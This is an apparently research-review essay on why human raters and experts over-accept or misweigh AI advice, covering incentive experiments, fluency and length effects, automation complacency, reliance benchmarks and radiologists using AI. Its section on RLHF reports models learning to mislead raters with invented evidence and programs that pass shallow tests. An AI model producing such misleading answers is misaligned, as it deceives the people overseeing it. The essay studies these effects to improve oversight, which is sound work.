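| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no stakes | Declined, with stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, with stakes |
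|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4 | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Money reduced reliance on the AI. In Study 3, people requested advice on 4.53 of the six questions with money at stake, compared with 5.27 without, and in all three experiments those with AI advice gave more correct answers when they were paid for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI advice affects people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to use it. But even with money at stake, people with AI advice declined no more than 8% of the questions.

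When gains and losses are equal, answering a question is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and declining loses nothing. In Study 3, people with AI advice and money at stake lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while people without advice lost about half a cent.

The effort of checking can't explain this loss, because declining took less work than requesting advice and copying it. The participants' overconfidence explains it better. In Study 2, people with AI advice and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average but answered only 17% of the questions correctly. If they had been right as often as they expected, answering every question would have earned them almost 5 cents per question, so their decisions made sense given what they believed.

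How much of this counts as bias depends on what the participants could have known. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't be sensible delegation, since it was almost always wrong. But the participants had to judge it without knowing the correct answers. When the researchers gave the questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others, so people familiar with such models had some reason to expect good answers.

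But that doesn't excuse all of the mistakes. When no money was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out.

### When more effort does not help

Experiments with bonuses of 10 or 20 cents don't show whether people would make good judgements if a mistake really mattered. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this, without AI, on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students answered questions that commonly mislead people. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others about $130, which was more than the median participant's monthly income.

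The larger bonus made students spend about 40% more time on each question, but it clearly improved their answers only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. It did not significantly improve their answers to probability problems or a logic puzzle with cards. It also did not weaken anchoring. When students saw an irrelevant number before estimating a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, the number influenced their estimates just as much with $130 at stake.

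Enke and colleagues suggest that people can easily disprove the intuitive answers in the reflection test once they stop to think, while the other problems require a way of reasoning that effort alone doesn't supply. Shaw and Nave used the same kind of test, so incentives were unusually likely to help their participants. Anchoring is one way an AI's answer might mislead a rater, and a bonus may do little to prevent it. But the students couldn't look up Jupiter in a reference book, while a rater who can open a source can use extra effort to reach a better verdict.

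The students may still have stopped too early. At a given level of pay, each additional minute on a problem was associated with a chance of success about one percentage point higher. If the extra time caused the improvement, a minute was worth about 65 cents to students in the $130 group, who were paid for one of their two questions, chosen at random. That is almost an hour's income, since the median monthly income of about $120 comes to 75 cents an hour if earned over 160 hours. Yet nobody used all of the 100 minutes available. The students rated their certainty on the reflection test at 6.2 out of 7, so many probably saw no reason to continue.

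Enke and colleagues say their results cast doubt on theories such as rational inattention, in which biases shrink as the stakes rise. This objection is fair if more effort reliably improves the answer, but weaker for problems on which effort achieves little, because a person who knows this has no reason to try harder.

Earlier experiments on crowdwork, in which many people do small tasks online, point to the same condition. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that paying people more per task led them to do more tasks but not to do them better, as one would expect if pay depends on quantity. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues studied pay for good work in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). According to the summary in *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), they found that it improved quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better results.

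Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a more realistic test of an accuracy bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People on Prolific checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checking assistant. The bonus did not improve their work overall or make them rely less on the assistant when it was wrong.

### Paying people to work without the AI

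Holstein and colleagues tried rewarding independent work directly. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or does the task alone. Let γ be the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. The person accepts the AI's answer if

> AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ ÷ (γ + β)

For example, if a correct answer earns 6p, there is no penalty for a wrong one, and the effort of answering without the AI (λ) is worth 1p, a person does best by accepting the AI's answer even when the AI is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. To cancel this advantage, a bonus for answering correctly without the AI must equal λ divided by the person's chance of being right alone, or about 1.7p for someone who is right 60% of the time.

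To test the idea, the researchers asked 180 people to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images within five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6p for any correct answer. The second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had chosen to solve the image. The third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

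| | 6p for any correct answer | Bonus for solving any image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image but entered the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

A few pence greatly changed what people chose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they defer to AI without considering an alternative. But their accuracy hardly changed. Some participants wrote that they had chosen to solve images to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. The differences in accuracy are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to measure reliably with 60 people per group, although they are highly significant in the study's weighted tests.

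Both bonuses also discouraged people from using the AI when it was better than they were. On those images, the first group accepted its answer 73.4% of the time, compared with 29.7% in the second group and 52.3% in the third. A buyer who paid raters for each rejection could similarly discourage them from accepting good AI answers.

None of these experiments compares a piece rate with an hourly wage for judging AI output. Holstein and colleagues' time limit resembled a piece rate, since people who spent longer on one image had less time to earn money from the rest. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues did compare the two pay schemes, but their workers packed envelopes. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same AI answers and the same average hourly earnings, but pay one group by the task and the other by the hour. If raters skip checks because checking reduces their earnings, the hourly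 group should approve fewer wrong answers, provided they have some reason to catch them.

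## Studies of people judging language-model answers

Participants in most of the experiments so far judged mazes, puzzles, pictures or single figures, but raters mostly judge prose. By the time they have read an answer, they know how easy it was to read. Whether they are wrong to be swayed by this depends on how well ease of reading predicts that an answer is true.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

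People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and called more of them true when the text contrasted strongly with its background. People also find an aphorism more convincing when it rhymes. Psychologists have often treated this effect as an error because contrast and rhyme don't affect whether a statement is true.

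Reber and Unkelbach argue that the habit is usually sound. Experimenters tend to make half of the easy statements false, but in ordinary life people meet the true version of a fact more often than any particular false version, and speakers mostly say what they believe. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a statement is true once we know that it is easy to take in:

> P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

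Their analysis covers statements that feel easy because people have met them before. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements feel equally easy, so those terms cancel and the probability that an easy statement is true equals P(true), the share of the statements people meet that are true. If that share is above half, believing what feels easy is better than guessing.

With written answers, the sign can be much stronger, because people who know a subject often write about it more clearly. Suppose that people write the answers a rater sees and that 80% are right. If 90% of the right answers read well but only 30% of the wrong ones do, the chance that a well-written answer is right is

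> 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.72 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 92%

Badly written answers are right only 36% of the time. A rater can work efficiently by approving the polished answers and checking only the badly written ones, which make up 22% of all answers but contain 70% of the errors.

Now suppose that a language model writes the answers. Again 80% are right, but 98% of the right answers and 96% of the wrong ones read well. The chance that a well-written answer is right becomes

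> 0.98 × 0.8 ÷ (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 0.784 ÷ 0.976 ≈ 80%

A rater who keeps the old habit believes that about 8% of polished answers are wrong, when the true figure is about 20%, the same as for an answer the rater hasn't read. If a check costs $4, as in the earlier example, this rater would think it breaks even only when catching an error is worth about $74, but the true threshold is about $29. This is an example of the weaker kind of bias.

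In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had polished. They tended to prefer the polished versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

*Truth feels easy* describes experiments in which people found true statements easier to read than false ones, but only if they already knew which were which. So a rater who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether a response is true from how easy it feels to read.

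This habit can change, however. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment in which people first saw statements they knew to be true or false, and all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards, they were more inclined to believe statements that were hard to read. Feedback on audit questions, for example, could presumably teach raters similarly that polish is weak evidence of accuracy.

Fluency also seems to have only a modest effect on judgments of truth, at least in the laboratory. In one experiment, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of them true, and rated 58.7% of the ones they had seen before as true. That is clearly more than half, but other influences could still explain much of why some raters approve most of the wrong answers they see.

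### Confident and long answers

Tone and length can mislead raters too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone using models that are now several generations old. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. People on Prolific then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

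The raters marked too few factual errors overall, missing more in authoritative answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the raters marked more. Answers in complex, technical language also contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' count, but the raters marked about as many in those as in the others, ignoring a clue that would have helped them.

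Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters look for shortcuts, so they give more weight to what they can see at a glance than to accuracy, which takes work to check. A separate group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and their scores fit this explanation. Refusals, which are obvious, lowered scores the most, while factual errors, which may take a web search to find, had a much smaller effect.

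Another result looks more like bias. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with the wrong question, and raters marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts separately. These raters were paying attention, since they rated the mismatched answer lower than the answer it was compared with more than 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression without noticing and that it affects their other judgements.

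In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how the length of a model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. They paid 301 participants about $12 an hour to read models' explanations of their answers and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

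Most of the participants did not know enough to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had little besides the explanation to go on. In human writing, length may be a reasonable clue, because people who know little about a subject usually struggle to explain it at length, but a language model can write a long explanation of any answer. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were evidently willing to use the wording as a guide, but the ordinary wording contained too little information about whether an answer was right.

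### Answers trained to win approval

RLHF could make these problems worse, because it trains a model to produce whatever earns approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing people's verdicts on the same models before and after RLHF. A version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs. Both models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are small and old by current standards.

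For the questions, 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

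RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved more of their answers. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for this task and the other with a reward model built from people's general preferences between chatbots. They calculated the over-acceptance rates below only from items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

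| Task | Over-acceptance before RLHF | Over-acceptance after RLHF | All wrong verdicts before RLHF | All wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

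The raters were still making an effort after RLHF. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more test cases, with more variety. If they had approved more wrong answers because they were saving effort, these figures should have fallen.

The raters also seem to have worked harder than the money alone justified. If a rater's time is worth $20 an hour, three minutes cost $1. A correct judgment earned an extra $1.50, so even a perfect check would have earned a rater only 75 cents more, on average, than a coin toss.

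However, Wen and colleagues had removed many of the people who might have put in less effort. They hired 45 people for the question-answering task and dropped ten after a training phase, mainly for low accuracy and especially for agreeing blindly with the model. They also dropped ten of their 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness. The results therefore describe fairly conscientious raters, and a company that screens less strictly may have many who are less careful.

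### Why the time limit still matters

The three-minute limit was too short for a full check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, a rater could read about a fifth of a passage. The programmers also came close to their limit, averaging more than nine minutes.

Before RLHF, raters could often reject a wrong answer without checking it fully. The model's arguments contradicted themselves or cited clearly irrelevant evidence, and its faulty programs often failed the first test a rater tried. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more relevant, even when the model had invented it. The faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests. Raters therefore caught fewer errors with quick checks, and they didn't have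 time for longer ones.

The exponential formula from Lijo's model of checking gives a rough estimate of how much longer errors took to find, assuming that raters approve every answer in which they find no error. With the task-specific reward model, an over-acceptance rate of 41.0% after three minutes implies that finding an error took 3.4 minutes on average, and a rate of 65.1% implies 7.0 minutes. Raters would have needed a little over six minutes per answer to bring the rate back down to 41.0%. For the programs, the same calculation gives an increase in the average time to find an error from 7.4 to 12.6 minutes.

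The time limit can therefore explain the increase even if the raters were neither lazy nor deferential. But everyone on a task had the same limit, so the study can't show how much extra checking time would have helped.

The raters' stated confidence suggests that lack of time was not the whole problem. Raters who knew they had run out of time should have been unsure, and the form let them say so. Yet after RLHF, raters approved more wrong answers to the questions while reporting 100% confidence. Their pay for these judgements didn't depend on their stated confidence, so they may have chosen the number loosely, but many seem to have been persuaded that the answers were right.

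The programmers were more cautious. They gave most of their additional wrong approvals with 75% confidence, which lowered their expected earnings. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and an incorrect one $1. At 75%, the amounts were $4 and $2. A rater with an even chance of being right would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75%. These raters appear to have known that their tests might have missed something, and to have reported that doubt anyway.

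### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training in this study was not ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only score arguments on whether they sounded right.

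Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. This suggests that a model learns to be correct when the training makes that possible. But they re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't ask people to judge the new answers. The programming data was also truncated, though less severely, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

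Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies also have to shorten their training texts. They had withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. By their account, this lack of time to check is part of the cause of misleading answers. This is consistent with one of their own tests, in which over-acceptance increased much less when they rewarded the models for actual correctness instead.

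The dispute is about how often normal training produces such answers, and it doesn't affect the over-acceptance rates that Wen and colleagues measured.

### Showing raters the evidence or the verdict

If raters lack the time to search, a tool that searches for them should help. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that does this and tested which parts of its output raters should see. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and took the correct verdicts from a panel of trained fact-checkers.

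Jain and colleagues first had 475 people on Prolific judge the sentences without the tool. They paid the raters by the hour, at a rate they don't report, and asked them to put quality ahead of quantity. The raters completed about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. The AI fact-checker, which searched the web and gave its own verdict, was right 87.7% of the time.

On these figures, raters who always copied the AI's verdict would have been more accurate than those who checked for themselves, and would have done almost no work. Copying would be sensible for the rater, but it would give the buyer nothing of value, because the buyer already has the AI's verdicts and is paying for information beyond them.

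Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and used people for the rest. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the other numbers in its row.

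| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The quotations made raters more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were not significantly more or less accurate overall than unaided raters.

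Over-acceptance here means accepting the AI fact-checker's verdict on a sentence. A wrong verdict can lead a rater to reject a true sentence or approve a false one.

### The cost of checking and the cost of copying

We can explain much of this pattern by separating the effort of checking from the effort of copying, which means entering the AI's verdict as one's own. Quotations make checking easier but give the rater no verdict to copy, so the rater still has to read them. When the AI's verdict is on the screen, copying it takes almost no effort, so raters need a larger benefit from checking to justify the extra work.

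Results from two other versions of the tool fit this explanation. Raw search results, without selected quotations, neither helped nor harmed raters, probably because they still had to find the relevant lines. In the other version, raters saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, so they had no single verdict to copy and much more to read. They were no more accurate than without help, and there was no sign that they relied on the AI too much.

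Earlier research had similar findings. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2023 study by Si and colleagues found that people checking facts avoided over-reliance on AI when they saw retrieved sources. Explanations that set out both sides also reduced over-reliance, but made people too reluctant to trust the AI when it was right. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI studied a critic model, which points out possible errors in another model's work. The critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Critics that caught more real problems also tended to report more imaginary ones. Raters may save little time if they check every criticism, but they add nothing if they copy them all without checking.

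But ease of copying can't fully explain what Jain and colleagues found. The AI's verdict was easiest to copy when it appeared alone, yet it did statistically significant harm only when reasoning or a confidence score came with it. The result for the verdict alone was close to significance, so the verdict may still have done a smaller amount of harm that the experiment was not large enough to detect.

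Raters were not rushing either, since every form of help made them spend longer on each sentence. The accuracy bonus, which doubled an hour's pay for anyone who got at least 80% right, slowed them down further. It raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but it did not reduce the harm from seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict. These raters seem to have read a convincing argument and believed it, as Wen and colleagues' raters did.

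Effort-saving may have played such a small part because these raters were paid by the hour, so copying a verdict earned them nothing extra. A piece rate would give raters a strong incentive to copy. On the difficult sentences, unaided raters were right 6.8 percentage points more often than they would have been by copying every verdict. If a check takes 2.4 minutes and the rater's time is worth $12 an hour, each check costs 48 cents, so a correct verdict would have to be worth about $7 to the rater to justify checking.

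### What happens with practice

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence score, were now less accurate than those who worked alone (70.0% compared with 74.1%).

The same two factors can also explain this. Practised raters are better at finding sources, so quotations save them less work. The AI's verdict is as easy to copy as before and wrong just as often, but raters who copy it are now giving up a better judgement of their own.

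Some of the improvement may have come from raters taking more time. Raters in the later experiments averaged 13 sentences an hour, about half the original pace, although most of them had the tool, which slows people down. Whatever the cause, a company that tests such a tool on new raters can't assume it will still help them after some practice.

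## Comparing people with the best possible strategy

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers slowed down when a bonus was at stake, as the cost explanation predicts, but this doesn't show that they checked the right amount. In Lijo's model, if 20% of answers are wrong and a rater gains $30 from each error caught, the rater does best to spend 5.9 minutes checking each answer. Suppose that when the reward rises to $30, one rater goes from five minutes to six and another from none to one. Both respond in the predicted direction by adding a minute, but only the first ends up close to 5.9 minutes.

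To tell bias from a sensible response, a researcher needs to know the best result anyone could achieve with the same information, costs and payoffs. This benchmark also shows how many mistakes to expect from someone using the best possible strategy. Even with 5.9 minutes of checking, the ideal rater in Lijo's model approves 56% of the wrong answers, so an over-acceptance rate of 56% alone is not evidence of bias.

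### Complacency and the optimal rate of monitoring

Researchers who study automation have had the same argument about whether people who supervise reliable machines become complacent and stop watching them. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they check an instrument less often than is optimal. An operator with many instruments can't watch them all at once, and should look less often at the ones that seldom fail. Even an ideal operator will therefore miss some failures while looking elsewhere. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki add that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

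*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation with one automated task among several. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare people's monitoring with the pattern that has the lowest penalty. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored inefficiently, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

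In that simulation, the best monitoring pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the models of rating, rarer errors justify less checking. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which model defines the best strategy.

### Doing worse than the machine alone

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) used a task for which they could calculate the optimum. Participants looked at squares of blue and orange dots, mixed 52% to 48%, and decided which colour was more common. In some blocks of trials, an automated aid gave its judgement first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and learned after each picture whether their own answer was right.

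The researchers measured how well people could tell the two kinds of picture apart with a statistic called sensitivity:

> *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of mostly orange pictures that a person calls orange, and the false-alarm rate is the share of mostly blue ones that they call orange. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means guessing, and 5 is nearly perfect. If the person and the aid make their errors independently, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

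> √(*d*′ of the person² + *d*′ of the aid²)

The table gives approximate figures for the first experiment, calculated from its average hit and false-alarm rates.

| | Sensitivity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Person with the aid | 2.6 | 90% |
| Copying the aid every time | 3.0 | 93% |
| Best combination of the two | 3.6 | 96% |

The aid helped, but people who used it did worse than if they had copied it every time. A wish to save effort can't explain this, because copying would have been both easier and more accurate. Deference can't explain it either, because people moved towards the aid's judgement less than they should have.

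The aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, but people did just as well in a second experiment without that number. In a third experiment, they gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each mistake, and the gap remained. But the points had no cash value, so this was a weak test of incentives.

When the aid gives only a colour, the best strategy for someone with a sensitivity of 2 still leads them to follow about 60% of its wrong judgements, because the dots are ambiguous and the aid is usually right. The participants' response patterns imply that they followed only around 40%. They therefore over-accepted less than an ideal user would, but they also gave fewer correct answers overall.

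Other experiments found similar shortfalls. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people working with an aid combined judgements much less efficiently than pairs of people did, and attributed this to people using the aid too little. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people comparing faces also used an aid inefficiently, and *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the pattern in security screening.

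These tasks show that people can weigh advice badly even when they have nothing to gain by it. But they aren't evidence that raters trust language models too little, because the advice was a colour label, with no persuasive argument, and participants couldn't look up the answer.

### How much to trust, and which answers

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This judges people by hindsight, because they have to decide before they know which advice is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing them with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. When a person's own judgement differs from the AI's, the ideal decision-maker follows whichever is more likely to be right. The comparison uses four payoffs:

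- *R*₀ is the payoff from always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever is better.
- *R* is the ideal decision-maker's payoff from choosing between them case by case.
- *R*ₘ is the best payoff for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but chooses the right cases.
- *B* is the real person's payoff.

The shortfall then divides into two parts:

> reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)
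>
> discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a rater disagrees with the AI on 100 yes-or-no questions. Fifty are about geography, where the AI is right 90% of the time. The other 50 are about the rater's own trade, where the AI is right only 30% of the time and the rater is right 70% of the time.

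| Strategy | Follows the AI on geography | Follows the AI on the trade | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (*R*₀) | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Choose the best source each time (*R*) | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow the AI 60 times, in the best cases (*R*ₘ) | 50 | 10 | 76 |
| The real rater (*B*) | 40 | 20 | 64 |

The rater follows the AI 60 times when 50 would be best. The reliance loss is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, while the discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Warning this rater to trust the AI less would help only a little, because the rater mainly needs to learn which subjects the AI is good at.

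Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. People did rely on it too much, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on.

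However, this framework assumes that the ideal decision-maker takes in everything on the screen without effort, so a rater who sensibly skips a long check also shows a discrimination loss. To judge whether the rater's choice was rational, a researcher would have to subtract the cost of checking from each payoff.

A rough comparison is possible for Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences, where people checked a language model's claims. Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would reach 84.8%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 69.8%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points out of a possible 17.5. But the 84.8% assumes perfect hindsight, so the best achievable result must be lower.

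### How radiologists weigh an AI's opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how much weight experts give to AI advice. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimates of the probability of disease. The true diagnosis often could not be known, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. By this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and combining its estimates well with the radiologists' own judgment would have been more accurate still.

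The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' estimates:

> log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

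An ideal radiologist would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

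Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's evidence taken alone would multiply the odds by ten. If that evidence is entirely new, the estimate should rise to 71%. If it comes only from a shadow the radiologist has already considered, the estimate should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at 35% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

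Simple deference doesn't easily explain these results, because people who deferred would have given the AI too much weight. The results don't rule out deference by some people or in some cases. The weights varied between radiologists, and a person who gives too little weight to good advice on average can still be misled by bad advice.

Saving effort doesn't explain the results well either. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that paid them by the case, so they could have used the AI to finish faster, but they took about 4% longer with it. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, but the bonus made no significant difference. In Chen and colleagues' model, advice can lead rational people to worse decisions because they investigate less once they have it. The extra time counts against that explanation, although time is an imperfect measure of attention.

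Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist using AI. The same might be true of some rating work, but a rater who reads a persuasive argument for an answer faces a different problem from a radiologist who sees only a probability.

### Can hidden effort explain anything?

The claim that raters are rational becomes impossible to test if any departure from these benchmarks can be explained by the unmeasured mental effort of weighing evidence. Almost any behaviour can look optimal if that effort is assumed to be large enough. A rater who never checks could be said to find checking very unpleasant, and one who checks everything could be said to enjoy it, so no evidence could count against the claim.

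Huang and colleagues proved with a mathematical model that poor oversight can occur without bias. But they chose the costs in their main illustration themselves, so the model can't show that bias is absent from any real workplace.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the cost of checking separately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did when they asked how many credits people would give up for an easier check. They then have to keep that cost fixed and predict new choices. Suppose a rater needs at least 42 cents to do a check when nothing else depends on it, and the check finds 70% of errors. Checking then breaks even when the reward for catching an error is $3 if 20% of answers are wrong, $6 if 10% are, and $12 if 5% are. A $4 reward should therefore make the rater check only at the 20% error rate, and an $8 reward only at 20% and 10%.

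One measured cost gives six predictions, any of which could fail. If the rater knows that 20% of answers are wrong and still skips the check when the reward is $8, a cost of 42 cents can't be the reason. If the defender says the rater was tired, a researcher can measure the cost again at the end of a shift. Vasconcelos and colleagues took the first step by putting a price on effort, but didn't use that price to predict when the same people would catch errors.

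Some behaviour is hard to justify however much weight we give to saving effort. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, copying the aid would have been both easier and more accurate, so taking effort into account makes people's choices look worse. Perhaps they enjoyed judging for themselves, but that would also have to be measured separately.

### When a bias is an efficient habit

The psychologist Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a bias can be an efficient use of limited thought, using anchoring as their example. As *Pause before action* summarizes their model, a person starts from the anchor and considers small changes to it, one at a time. The person is more likely to accept a change if the new value seems probable and the current one doesn't. Each step takes effort, so it can be sensible to stop before the anchor's influence has disappeared.

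In a simplified example, someone's estimate starts 40 units from the value they would reach with unlimited thought, and each step of thinking removes a fifth of the remaining distance. If each unit of error costs 1 cent and each step costs 2 cents, the best policy is to stop after seven steps, with an error of about eight units. If each unit of error costs 5 cents instead, the best policy is to stop after 14 steps, with an error of less than two units.

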